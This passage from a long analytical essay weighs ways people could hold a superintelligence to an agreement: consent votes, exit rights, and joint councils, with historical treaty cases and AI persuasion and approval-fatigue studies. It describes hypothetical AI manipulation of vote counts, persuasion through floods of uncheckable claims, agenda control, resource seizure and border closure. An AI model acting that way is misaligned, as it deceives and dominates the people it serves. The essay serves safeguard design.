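The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa and Comanche the same three-fourths clause, which also covered the Apache who shared their reservation. In October 1892, 456 men signed an agreement to surrender the reservation, in present-day Oklahoma, in return for individual plots and $2 million. The government's agent, who would have received land under the agreement, certified that there were 562 adult men, which made the signatures sufficient. In 1899 the Interior Department told the Senate that a payment roll from early 1893 indicated that fewer than three-fourths of the adult men had signed.

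| Number of adult men | Share who signed | Compared with three-fourths |
|---|---|---|
| 562, by the agent's certificate | 81% | 34 more than needed |
| 639, counting men of 21 and over on the roll | 71% | 23 too few |
| 725, counting men over 18 on the roll | 63% | 87 too few |

Specifying the fraction of people who had to sign the treaty was not enough, because someone also had to keep the list of those entitled to sign. The agent who certified the number stood to gain from the result. A superintelligence that kept the register of living adults would have the same opportunity to manipulate the count, on a larger scale.

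The tribes also claimed that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre when the terms gave about $1. In 1899 a council attended by 571 men, more than had signed the agreement, protested to Congress. Congress changed some of the terms without asking the tribes again and attached the measure to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The bill became law in June 1900.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). The Court held that Congress had the power to override a treaty with an Indian tribe, so it did not decide whether enough men had signed or whether the interpreters had lied. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and told the tribes to seek any redress from Congress.

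The Court reasoned partly that if the clause were binding, Congress could not act in an emergency that required dividing the land if the tribes refused. A superintelligence could reasonably make the same argument about an approaching asteroid. But in this case, more than seven years passed between the signatures and the law, so Congress had plenty of time to ask the tribes again. An agreement with a superintelligence could provide for emergencies by including a narrow power that lapses within weeks unless people approve what the superintelligence did.

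Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). In 1955 the Indian Claims Commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land taken illegally. The 1980 judgment required courts to examine the historical record instead of presuming good faith, as *Lone Wolf* had, but it still gave the Sioux only money.

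These cases support the claim that a weaker party can prove a breach by counting and still get no remedy, at least when it wants back what it lost. The counts may have had some effect. The bill to carry out the 1892 agreement did not pass the Senate in the session when senators learned of the shortfall, though they may have had other reasons. The later awards also depended on divisions within the stronger side, since some legislators and judges were willing to hear claims against their own government. A single superintelligence might have no such divisions. In that case, a count showing that the required majority had not consented would prove that the superintelligence had broken its promise, but the weaker party would get no remedy unless someone else could force it to provide one.

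### Persuading people to sign

A superintelligence could meet a consent requirement without ignoring the count if it could persuade enough people to agree. The best experimental evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments.

In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The conversations typically took about fourteen minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

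The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the neutral chats did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

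The result of a consent vote depends on how many opponents change their minds. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose 60% of people already support halving the energy supply and 75% must agree. If persuaders reached every opponent and lost no supporters, support would rise to 70–74% at the human rates, which is too low to pass, and to 79% at the AI rate, which is enough.

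This is an illustration, not a forecast. A real campaign would not reach everyone, and paid volunteers discussing British policy may be easier to persuade than people deciding their own energy supply. The models in the experiments were also far from superintelligent. A superintelligence might be much more persuasive, or there might be a limit to how far any argument can change people's views.

Persuasion can improve consent when it changes someone's mind by teaching her something. But in these experiments, informing people and persuading them were hard to separate. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People whose conversation partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely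 to think that the partner had lied. A superintelligence could therefore meet a duty to inform people by giving them a large number of claims that they had no way to judge.

### Saying yes out of habit

People may also agree because they have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, asks permission to run a command, users approve 97% of the time. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

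The page also describes a test in which a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

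A majority vote would not correct this kind of inattention. If voters were as inattentive as the testers, about 86% would approve a dangerous change, more than enough to meet a three-quarters threshold. A larger electorate would make that result more certain. But if a single refusal triggered a closer look, sixteen independent reviewers would have a 90% chance of catching the problem. If each of them had already answered fifty requests, the chance would fall to about 56%.

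Claude Code's users were more demanding when the agent showed them a whole plan of work, and rejected 39% of plans. Some of these rejections may have been requests for small revisions. The contrast still suggests that people should vote on a few large changes and leave routine adjustments to some other procedure.

### Possible repairs

Some experimental evidence supports a delay between two votes. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the conversions in the energy vote faded in the same proportion, support would drop from 79% to about 63%, and a second vote would fail. But a superintelligence could keep talking to people during the delay, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

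Independent advisers could help people judge the claims. The Kiowa and Comanche relied on interpreters whom they later accused of misstating the price, so advisers' loyalty matters as much as their skill. People might use AI advisers, because Anthropic's automated check did much better than its testers. But a superintelligence might fool a weaker AI as easily as it fooled people, and an adviser clever enough to resist would be another superintelligence that people had to trust.

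Comprehension checks should test what people know rather than ask whether they feel informed, because participants in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. People independent of the superintelligence should write the questions. Excluding voters who fail would be dangerous, since literacy tests were once used to keep many Black Americans from voting. The agreement could instead require testing a random sample of voters and postponing the vote if too many misunderstood the proposal.

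Limiting the length and speed of the superintelligence's messages is more practical than a complete ban on persuasion, which is hardly possible because the superintelligence has to explain what it wants. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about fifty words and made it spend about ninety seconds on each, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A superintelligence might fit more into fifty words than those models did, but its opponents would at least have time to reply.

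| Repair | What people could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and a second vote | The dates, and how far support moved between the votes | Private persuasion during the delay |
| Independent advice | Who pays the advisers, and whether they ever recommend refusal | Whether the superintelligence has influenced them |
| Comprehension checks | Scores on questions with known answers | Facts that nobody knew to ask about |
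| Limits on persuasion | The length and timing of public messages | Private conversations, and messages passed on by other people |

People could also test how the superintelligence's campaign affects each vote by choosing 10,000 adults by lot, giving them only the written proposal and the advisers' report, and keeping them away from the campaign until they had voted. The result from a sample that large would usually be within one percentage point of how everyone would have voted under the same conditions. If the wider public voted yes by a much larger margin, the campaign would be the most likely reason. The agreement could then treat the vote as a refusal until people had examined what the superintelligence told everyone else.

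## The right to leave

If three-quarters of voters agree to halve the human energy supply, the people who voted no lose the energy anyway. But the example agreement also lets any person leave with the means to live elsewhere, and leaving, unlike winning a vote, does not require persuading anyone else.

Leaving could mean moving to territory that another AI runs. It could also mean staying on Earth but living without the superintelligence's services, with food and power from machines it does not control. Humanity as a whole might also end the agreement, as a state can withdraw from a treaty. This last option would be of limited use because people would still live beside the superintelligence, which would no longer owe them energy or land.

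A person can leave in one sense but not in another. *The Right to Emigrate* (Sharp, 2023) distinguishes leaving a state's territory from leaving a social group and from giving up citizenship. Similarly, someone could move to Mars and still depend on the superintelligence for air, or live in a city it runs without using its services.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to improve it by complaining, which he called voice. The two can support each other, since managers have more reason to listen to a customer who could go elsewhere. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives complaints more time to work.

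Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who would have complained most had switched to trucks, and their departure did not worry managers who could rely on public money.

An agreement with a superintelligence could go wrong in both ways. If the people who most hate the belt of solar collectors move away, fewer people will be left to veto the next one. *The Borders of Freedom*, a 1983 essay on emigration, observes that the people who leave are often the more adventurous, healthy and talented. A superintelligence that needs nothing from people would also have as little reason to care when people leave as the railway's managers had.

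### People who cannot afford to go

Political philosophers have mostly discussed exit from religious and cultural groups that restrict their own members. These groups are usually weak, but they control a member's home, schooling and marriage, so her position somewhat resembles that of a person under a superintelligence.

Chandran Kukathas relies on the right to leave more heavily than almost anyone. He imagines a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another and make their own rules. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of Kukathas's book, Norton (2003) explains that groups may therefore run themselves illiberally, and members who don't like it can leave. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right".

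Kukathas requires only that nobody forces a person to stay. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) discusses his example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has never wanted another life. He considers her free because she could leave, even if she does not know it. He also does not think that a community must limit what a person loses by leaving. An employer who raises a worker's pay increases what she would lose by quitting, but nobody thinks that the employer has wronged her.

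Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, objected that women may put up with a community's practices because they lack power, or because they have learned from childhood to think of themselves as inferior. Kukathas would let the state annul a forced marriage if the woman asked, but Okin pointed out that a family has many ways to keep a daughter from asking. She also argued that boys in ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel, who learned almost no secular subjects, were poorly prepared for any life except religious study.

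She accepted the right to leave as a protection. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) quotes her as saying that a liberal defence of group rights must let an individual's right to leave override the group's rights. Their dispute was over how much a person needs to really have that right.

To test Kukathas's view, Baccarini and Perhat imagine Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but does not know that she could live anywhere else. Telling her about other communities would not be enough, because she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived she would lack the skills to live decently. In reply to the example of the employer, they argue that all Meliha's alternatives are miserable and that her community's deliberate policies have made them so, which means her problem is not simply that she must give something up to leave.

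When people would lose a lot by leaving an arrangement with a superintelligence, we can ask whether the superintelligence has improved life inside the arrangement or made life outside it worse, although a single policy can do both. If the superintelligence gave everyone free food, people would be better off, but after two generations hardly anyone would know how to farm.

People who leave can lose more than money. Fagan draws on a study of married Hindu women in the Netherlands, who had the same legal right to divorce an abusive husband as anyone else. Some of them would have lost their community if they had divorced, and with it much of their sense of who they were. Someone whose work and friendships had depended on a superintelligence's services since childhood might face a similar loss.

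Okin's view is stronger, at least for an agreement meant to protect people from a much more powerful party. The example agreement follows her view by promising leavers the means to live, which raises the question of who would provide them. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has proposed an archipelago whose communities must educate their young people well enough to leave safely. Baccarini and Perhat expect this to fail, because leaders who want their community to survive have a reason to stop preparing people to leave it. A superintelligence that wanted people to stay would have the same reason to underfund departures. People would be safer if they already held the ships, seeds and tools when they signed the agreement, although the superintelligence might still be able to seize these supplies.

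People who leave also need somewhere to go. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, argues that the right to leave a religious community includes being able to enter a new one. Ben-Porath similarly wants liberal states to offer leavers "entrance paths", such as help finding work. The example agreement does not require anyone to admit people who leave. It also lets the superintelligence decide what happens on Mars, so by the time someone wants to leave, there might be no habitable place left unless the drafters reserve one.

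### When the threat of leaving works

The right to leave might also protect people who never use it, if the superintelligence would lose something when others left. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) presents a formal model of this. The model is not based on data, so it shows what follows from its assumptions rather than what a superintelligence would do.

The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare, wants something that people produce, such as zinc, and is too strong for any government to punish. Equally strong AIs control the areas around it. In each period it can trade with people, take everything, or skim, which means taking only some and leaving enough that people prefer to stay. It never trades, because taking always gets it more.

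If the AI takes everything, it gets *S* in that period. People then move some of their production to a rival's area and never return, so the AI gets only *s* in every later period. If it skims, it gets *T* in every period. Its choice depends on its discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. At *δ* = 0.9, for instance, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Skimming is at least as good when

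*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 20. The AI skims rather than taking everything if its discount factor is at least 0.75. At 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 280. Now suppose leaving becomes harder, so fewer people go and *s* rises to 35. Taking everything is then worth 415, and the same AI does so. Once *s* reaches 40, the AI gets 60 more in the first period by taking everything and loses nothing later, so the threat of leaving no longer deters it, however patient it is.

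| What the AI gets each period after people flee (*s*) | Share of production that leaves | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 35 | 65% | 0.92 |
| 40 | 60% | No value below 1 is enough |

The middle column assumes that people who stay produce as much as before and that the AI takes all of it. On those assumptions, the threat of leaving can hold the AI to skimming 40 only if the people who can leave account for more than 60% of production. If they accounted for only 10%, *s* would be 90, and the AI would hold back only if it could skim more than 90. A right to leave that only a few people can use therefore gives little protection to everyone else, unless those few produce most of what the AI wants.

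How quickly people can leave also matters. If leaving took ten years, and the AI could take everything in the meantime, the yearly discount factor needed in the first row would rise from 0.75 to about 0.97. An AI with a yearly factor of 0.95 would restrain itself if people could leave within a year, but not if they needed ten.

Even when the threat works, people lose 40 in every period. The AI can skim up to the point where people would rather leave, so it can skim more when leaving is harder. If *T* rose to 60 and *s* to 35, the threshold would fall to about 0.62. The AI would be more likely to refrain from taking everything, but people would be poorer. The right of exit could not by itself enforce the energy clause in an agreement with a superintelligence, because the superintelligence could cut the supply until staying was only slightly better than leaving.

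### Rivals, and a way out

Thompson shows that people would have good reason to carry out their threat to leave, because they would lose less under the rival than by staying after the local AI had taken everything. This depends on the rival taking less, which he suggests it might do if, for example, it wanted less zinc or were more benevolent. But the two AIs could also agree to send back anyone who fled, or to take equally large shares, and people would then have no better jurisdiction to move to.

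The model also gives the AI the power to take everything people own but not the power to stop them from leaving. East Germany could not stop millions of its citizens from moving west in the 1950s, so it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A superintelligence could presumably close a border more thoroughly. A written right of exit would not prevent this, but violating it, like violating a written veto, would be an early breach that rival AIs could react to.

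### Does a superintelligence need what people make?

If machines could produce everything the superintelligence wanted, it would lose nothing when people left, and threatening to leave would give them no leverage. Thompson replies with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much each gives up to do a task.

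Suppose a superintelligence can use an hour of computing to produce either 100 kilograms of zinc or ten designs for spacecraft. People mine far more slowly and cannot design spacecraft. If the superintelligence makes the zinc itself, it gives up ten designs, so it gains by buying the zinc from people for anything worth less than ten designs. Thompson concludes that even a much stronger AI would probably value human output, because it could better use its own attention on harder problems.

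The argument from comparative advantage works as long as computing time is scarce. A superintelligence could build more computers, or a simple mining robot that has no more valuable use. The argument also leaves out the land and energy that people use. Suppose a miner produces 3 kilograms of zinc a day, while a machine using the land and energy that support her would produce 10. A superintelligence that had to respect her property could still gain by trading with her, but one that was free to take her land would gain more by replacing her. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can benefit from trade, but it doesn't show that the stronger side prefers trade to theft or that the weaker side can live on what it earns. The argument is therefore most convincing early on, while machines are still scarce.

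Thompson argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, but might harm them as a side effect of its work. People could then pay it to stop, he says, if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce, and the greater the harm, the greater their incentive to find a way to pay. But that incentive does not give people anything the AI wants. Such an AI would also have no reason to stop people from leaving, so they might easily obtain a right to leave but find it useless as a threat.

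### When nobody can leave

In Thompson's next model people are trapped, because they cannot flee, because the AIs collude, or because one AI is far stronger than the rest. The AI can still take everything once or take a share each period, which he now calls taxing. The formula for when the AI holds back is the same as before, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have less incentive to produce. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a country's output does better by taxing it than by plundering it.

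In both models the AI restrains itself only if it is patient enough, and with the same numbers the threshold is again 0.75. The right of exit makes the biggest difference when the AI is too impatient to restrain itself. People who can leave then suffer one terrible period and smaller losses under a rival afterward, while people who cannot leave keep losing everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them short-term preferences, since a powerful AI that ignored the future would have no reason to leave people anything. But an AI's patience towards people also depends on how long it expects to need them. If there is a 10% chance each year that machines will make human output worthless, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 will act as if the factor were about 0.89,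 which is above the threshold of 0.75 but below the threshold of 0.92. If the chance is 25%, it will act as if the factor were about 0.74, which is below both thresholds.

This model offers people very little even when the AI is patient. Thompson applies it to slavery, where a patient AI would give its slaves food, education and medical care if that made them more productive, so they would survive but remain property. He also argues that such an AI might gain by accepting procedural limits on itself.

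People who cannot leave have one partial substitute for exit, which is to produce only what they need to live. In another of Thompson's models, an AI with a single chance to deal with them would then pay for goods in advance if it were patient enough, because there would be almost nothing to steal. This result again assumes that the AI wants the goods.

### What departures show

When people use a right of exit, others can see who leaves, hear from those whose requests the superintelligence refused, and find out how the leavers are living. This record would grow quickly, because thousands of people could leave in a year, whereas people might use a veto only once. But, as with objections that are easy to honour, a few thousand permitted departures would be almost no evidence of whether half of humanity could leave, and the threat in Thompson's model depends on departures on that scale.

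When few people leave, the rest may be content, but they may also be too poor to leave or unaware that they can. Sharp makes a related point about the old argument that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. For that to be true, they would have to know that staying counted as consent and have an alternative that did not require too great a sacrifice.

People could separate some of these explanations with an experiment. They might randomly assign people to four groups, then offer the first free passage and support, give the second reliable information about life elsewhere, provide the third with both, and leave the fourth alone. Suppose 1% of the fourth group left, 2% of the first and second, and 15% of the third. Cost and ignorance would then together be keeping many people from leaving, and removing only one of them would have little effect. If about 1% left in every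 group, most people would probably be content, unless the superintelligence had shaped their wishes.

How people fare after leaving is also useful evidence, but it is easy to misread. Ben-Porath describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some chose to leave, and the sect's leader sent others away. Many of those who left voluntarily struggled with unemployment and drugs, and she thinks their experience may have discouraged other boys from following. A superintelligence could likewise allow people to leave and let the misery of the first to go persuade everyone else to stay. A thriving colony could mislead people the other way if only the healthiest and boldest had gone there.

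People on Earth would also need a way to communicate with such a colony without relying on the superintelligence. Regular visits would help, as would a right to return, which would also make leaving less risky.

### What people cannot escape by leaving

People who are safe and comfortable may still have a claim to leave. Sharp points out that it would be wrong for Norway to stop its citizens from leaving, even though it protects their rights. One common defence of emigration, that it protects people whose basic rights are in danger, does not cover this case. He also argues that being able to leave makes unequal relations easier to escape. Leaving could therefore give people who object to living under a superintelligence's unchecked power something that no supply of land or energy can replace, provided there is somewhere its power does not reach.

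Leaving would not protect people if the superintelligence changed the atmosphere, because someone who moved to another continent or refused all of its services would still breathe the same air. Rival AIs would not help either. Thompson points out that pollution can be treated like theft, because it reduces the value of what people have without paying them for the loss. But the threat to flee works only if people would be better off under a rival. When the air is equally bad everywhere, moving gains them nothing, so the superintelligence has no reason to fear that they will go. Competition could even make the air worse, since each AI would get the whole benefit of its own factories and suffer only part of the damage.

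Leaving Earth would get people away from the air, but it would not save the things they wanted to protect. An astronomer who moves to Mars because of the belt of solar collectors would have a dark sky, but the sky above her old observatory would stay as bright as before, with one fewer person on Earth to object to it.

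## A standing say over shared domains

Humans and a superintelligence could share land by drawing a line across it, but near-Earth space is harder to divide. If each side owned half, a collision in one half could still scatter debris through the other, and a bright belt in either half could be visible to people living under both. Radio frequencies are easier to divide than near-Earth space but harder than land. The two sides could take separate bands, but strong transmitters leak into neighbouring bands, and someone would have to redraw the boundaries as needs changed.

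The example agreement gives these matters to a joint council but leaves open how much of a say its human members would have.

### Forms of say, and who sets the agenda

A say can range from a right to hear about plans to a power to block some of them. Whoever controls the agenda, by deciding what comes up, when and in what form, can make any of these rights useless.

| Form of say | What people get | How control of the agenda can empty it |
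|---|---|---|
| Notice | They learn of a plan before work starts | The notice arrives when the plan is too far along to change |
| Consultation | They can comment, and the superintelligence must consider the comments | It asks about the belt's colour after settling its size |
| Duty to give reasons | It must explain each decision and answer objections | It explains the design it chose, but not the ones it never put forward |
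| Seats on a joint body | They vote on each decision | It chooses the options and the order of the votes |
| Minority block | A set number of members can stop decisions on listed subjects | It files the plan under a subject that is not on the list |

The order of votes can determine the result even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose the council is choosing between no belt, a wide belt that is dim but takes up many orbits, and a narrow belt that is bright but leaves most orbits free. For simplicity, only the human members vote, and they form three equal groups.

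| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomers | No belt | Wide belt | Narrow belt |
| Energy users | Wide belt | Narrow belt | No belt |
| Satellite operators | Narrow belt | No belt | Wide belt |

If the superintelligence wants the narrow belt, it first asks the council to choose between the wide belt and no belt. The wide belt loses by two groups to one. The narrow belt then beats no belt, also by two to one. If the superintelligence wanted the wide belt, it would start with the narrow belt against no belt. The wide belt would then beat the narrow belt in the second vote, and the minutes would again record two fair votes.

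This works only when the groups' preferences form a cycle. Even then, the astronomers could prevent it by voting for the wide belt in the first round, because it would go on to beat the narrow one. A simpler method needs only one proposal. Suppose the human members want half of the usable orbits but will get only 10% if they reject the superintelligence's offer. They would do better to accept 11%. If rejection left them with 40%, the superintelligence would have to offer at least that much. The drafters should therefore decide in advance what happens when the council does not agree, and let any member add options to a vote.

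### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay gave each country a say over works on the River Uruguay, which they share, and created a joint commission to manage the river. A country planning works that might affect navigation, the river's flow or its water quality had to inform the commission, which had thirty days to decide whether the plan might seriously damage the other country. If the commission thought it might, or could not decide, the planning country had to send the other a full description. The other country then had 180 days to object, with technical reasons and suggested changes. If it did not respond in that time, the works could go ahead. If it objected, the two countries had another 180 days to negotiate.

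The commission needed both countries' agreement for every decision, so either could have deadlocked it. The drafters sensibly made a deadlock lead to full notice rather than approval.

In the early 2000s the Spanish company ENCE and the Finnish company Botnia planned pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank. The 2010 judgment of the International Court of Justice records that the commission asked Uruguay about ENCE's mill in October 2002 and April 2003. Uruguay sent a summary written for the public, which the commission considered inadequate, so the commission asked twice more. On 9 October 2003 Uruguay gave the mill its initial environmental authorisation, and only afterwards sent Argentina the environmental assessment. In February 2005 Uruguay authorised Botnia's mill without having sent the commission any documents about it.

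The two governments then set up a group of experts, which met twelve times to negotiate. Meanwhile, Uruguay authorised a chimney, concrete foundations and a port for Botnia's mill. The talks failed in early February 2006, Argentina went to the Court in May, and the mill opened in November 2007. ENCE never built its mill on the disputed site.

Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans, and that Uruguay could do preparatory work during the talks. The Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that information from a company could not replace notice from the government and that negotiations would be pointless if one side could build while they continued. It found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, with only the judge Uruguay had appointed for the case voting against.

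But the treaty gave Argentina no veto. Once the talks failed, Uruguay could build at its own risk, so its breach ended that February.

Argentina also accused Uruguay of failing to prevent pollution, which Argentina had to prove. Argentina's scientists reported industrial chemicals in the water, deformed plankton and a fish with high levels of dioxins, but the Court found no clear evidence that the mill was responsible. By eleven votes to three, it held that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. Judge Vinuesa, Argentina's appointee, dissented, arguing that Uruguay had breached those duties before the mill opened and citing its choice of a vulnerable site.

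Argentina asked the Court to order the mill dismantled, award compensation for losses in tourism and farming, and require guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future. The Court refused all three requests and decided that declaring the breach was enough, since Uruguay could lawfully have built the mill after the talks and had not violated its duties to protect the river. It saw no need for guarantees because it presumed that Uruguay would act in good faith next time.

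Uruguay ignored the treaty's procedure, but nobody could prove that it had made the river dirtier than the treaty allowed. If the treaty had contained only outcome terms, Uruguay would not have been found in breach. But Argentina lost the chance to argue for another site or design while changes were still cheap. Nobody can tell how much that chance was worth, because Uruguay might have heard Argentina's arguments and built the same mill anyway.

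If a declaration were the only remedy in an agreement with a superintelligence, the superintelligence would have little reason to wait before building. The drafters could require it to remove any works it began too early. They should also check how long the procedure protects them. The periods in the river treaty add up to 390 days, and a superintelligence could easily wait that long before doing what it had always intended.

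The subjects an agreement covers also matter. The Court refused to consider Argentina's complaints about noise and the look of the mill because the treaty did not cover them. Likewise, a council with authority only over collisions and radio interference could not consider complaints about a bright night sky.

The case also supports a practical argument for procedural terms. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée observes in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* that breaches of procedure are easier to prove than environmental harm, and that holding states to procedures can sometimes lead them to correct harmful conduct. Argentina could prove the procedural breaches largely by comparing dates, but its pollution claim depended on disputed chemistry. This difference in how easily breaches can be proved would probably be greater with a superintelligence, because people who could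 not follow its science could still tell whether it had started building before the talks ended.

Brunnée also discusses a later case, where Costa Rica built a road near its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risks. The Court again found a procedural breach but no breach of the duty to prevent harm, because Nicaragua had not shown significant harm. Judge Dugard agreed that the duty to assess risks should be independent of the duty to prevent harm. Otherwise, he warned, a state whose project had turned out to be harmless could claim that no assessment had been needed. A superintelligence could likewise claim that it had known the belt was safe, but that would not excuse it from a separate duty to consult.

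### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Argentina could delay the mill but not block it. A stronger arrangement lets a minority on a joint body stop certain decisions. The Northern Ireland Assembly has one, which comes from the 1998 Good Friday Agreement. If thirty members sign a petition of concern, a measure needs cross-community support instead of a simple majority, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. In practice, either unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, or nationalists, who want a united Ireland, can then block it. Thirty members were 28% of the Assembly in 1998 and have been a third of it since it shrank in 2017.

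Members tabled 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, 86 of them from unionist parties, the political scientist Jon Tonge told MPs (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had enough seats to table them alone. Welfare reform was the most common subject, and the DUP opposed 47 amendments to a single welfare bill (The Detail, *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*). Nationalist parties and a Green member then used petitions to block the bill's final stages, which led to a revised deal. Members also used petitions to shield ministers from censure and to defeat same-sex marriage (Deb, *Judicialising the legislative process*, 2021).

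The total overstates the number of separate disputes. *Petitions of Concern*, a paper on the Assembly's website, notes that members often table a separate petition for each amendment to the same bill. Still, few of these subjects look like threats by one community to the other.

As a safeguard against such uses, the 1998 agreement allowed a special committee to examine whether a measure met equality and human rights requirements. The Assembly was supposed to vote on whether to skip that step. In practice, thirty signatures are enough, whatever the subject, because the committee procedure is never followed, according to Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes* (2026), a post on a Northern Irish politics blog.

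The UK Parliament tightened the rules with the *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022*. The signatures can no longer all come from one party, members cannot use petitions to block sanctions for misconduct, and thirty members must confirm a petition after a fourteen-day wait. But members were already using petitions less. *The Fourth Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Lewis, 2022) recorded none in the six months to January 2022. The DUP had fallen below thirty seats in 2017, which may explain more of the decline than any change in the rules.

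The reform did not limit petitions to their original purpose. In June 2026 unionists used one to block an amendment raising the age of criminal responsibility from ten to fourteen for most offences. The DUP and a smaller ally needed four more signatures, which four Ulster Unionists supplied. In November the DUP tabled a petition against a bill on Irish-language schooling, a subject closer to one community's identity, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026).

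The Northern Ireland Assembly also took years to adapt its own rules. In January 2026 the SDLP, a nationalist party, complained that the rules needed to apply the reform were still missing (*O'Toole*, 2026). The Assembly announced draft rules that November, including one for a committee to examine each petition (*Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*). Restricting one way of blocking decisions may only lead blockers to use another. CAJ (2021), a Belfast human rights group, warned that other mechanisms would continue to serve as vetoes.

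A council with a superintelligence would need someone independent to rule, before the block took effect, on whether a plan falls under a listed subject. The drafters should fix the number of seats on each side, since a group of AIs could easily add members. They would also have to decide whether the superintelligence may use the block as well. If it could, it might stop people from limiting a belt that already existed.

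### When one side cannot follow the other

Unionists and nationalists can at least understand each other's proposals. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He uses philosophical argument to work out what happens without that assumption. His example is a single superintelligence that has a limited public role, such as checking compliance with treaties, and at least tries to do its job. Human institutions can suspend or replace it and must regularly renew its authority.

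| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and repairing it would need new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
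| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and repairing it would need new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Fails, but better design might repair it |

Rost expects subsidiarity to fail because the superintelligence's role would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more work because it did the first tasks well, and emergencies would push it beyond its limits. The boundaries between subjects are also vague. He thinks independent reviewers could enforce written limits. He also suggests having several superintelligences check one another, so that one failure would not be fatal.

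Legitimacy is harder to repair if no human mind could follow the reasoning. Rost distinguishes this from reasoning that people cannot read yet but could follow with better tools. He accepts that the failure would become an engineering problem if a superintelligence's reasoning turned out to be merely unreadable for now.

He also rightly points out that checks can fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on the same human ability to judge what it was doing. Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of bad decisions. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same bad decision about 3% of the time. If they all depend on the same understanding, that could rise to 30%.

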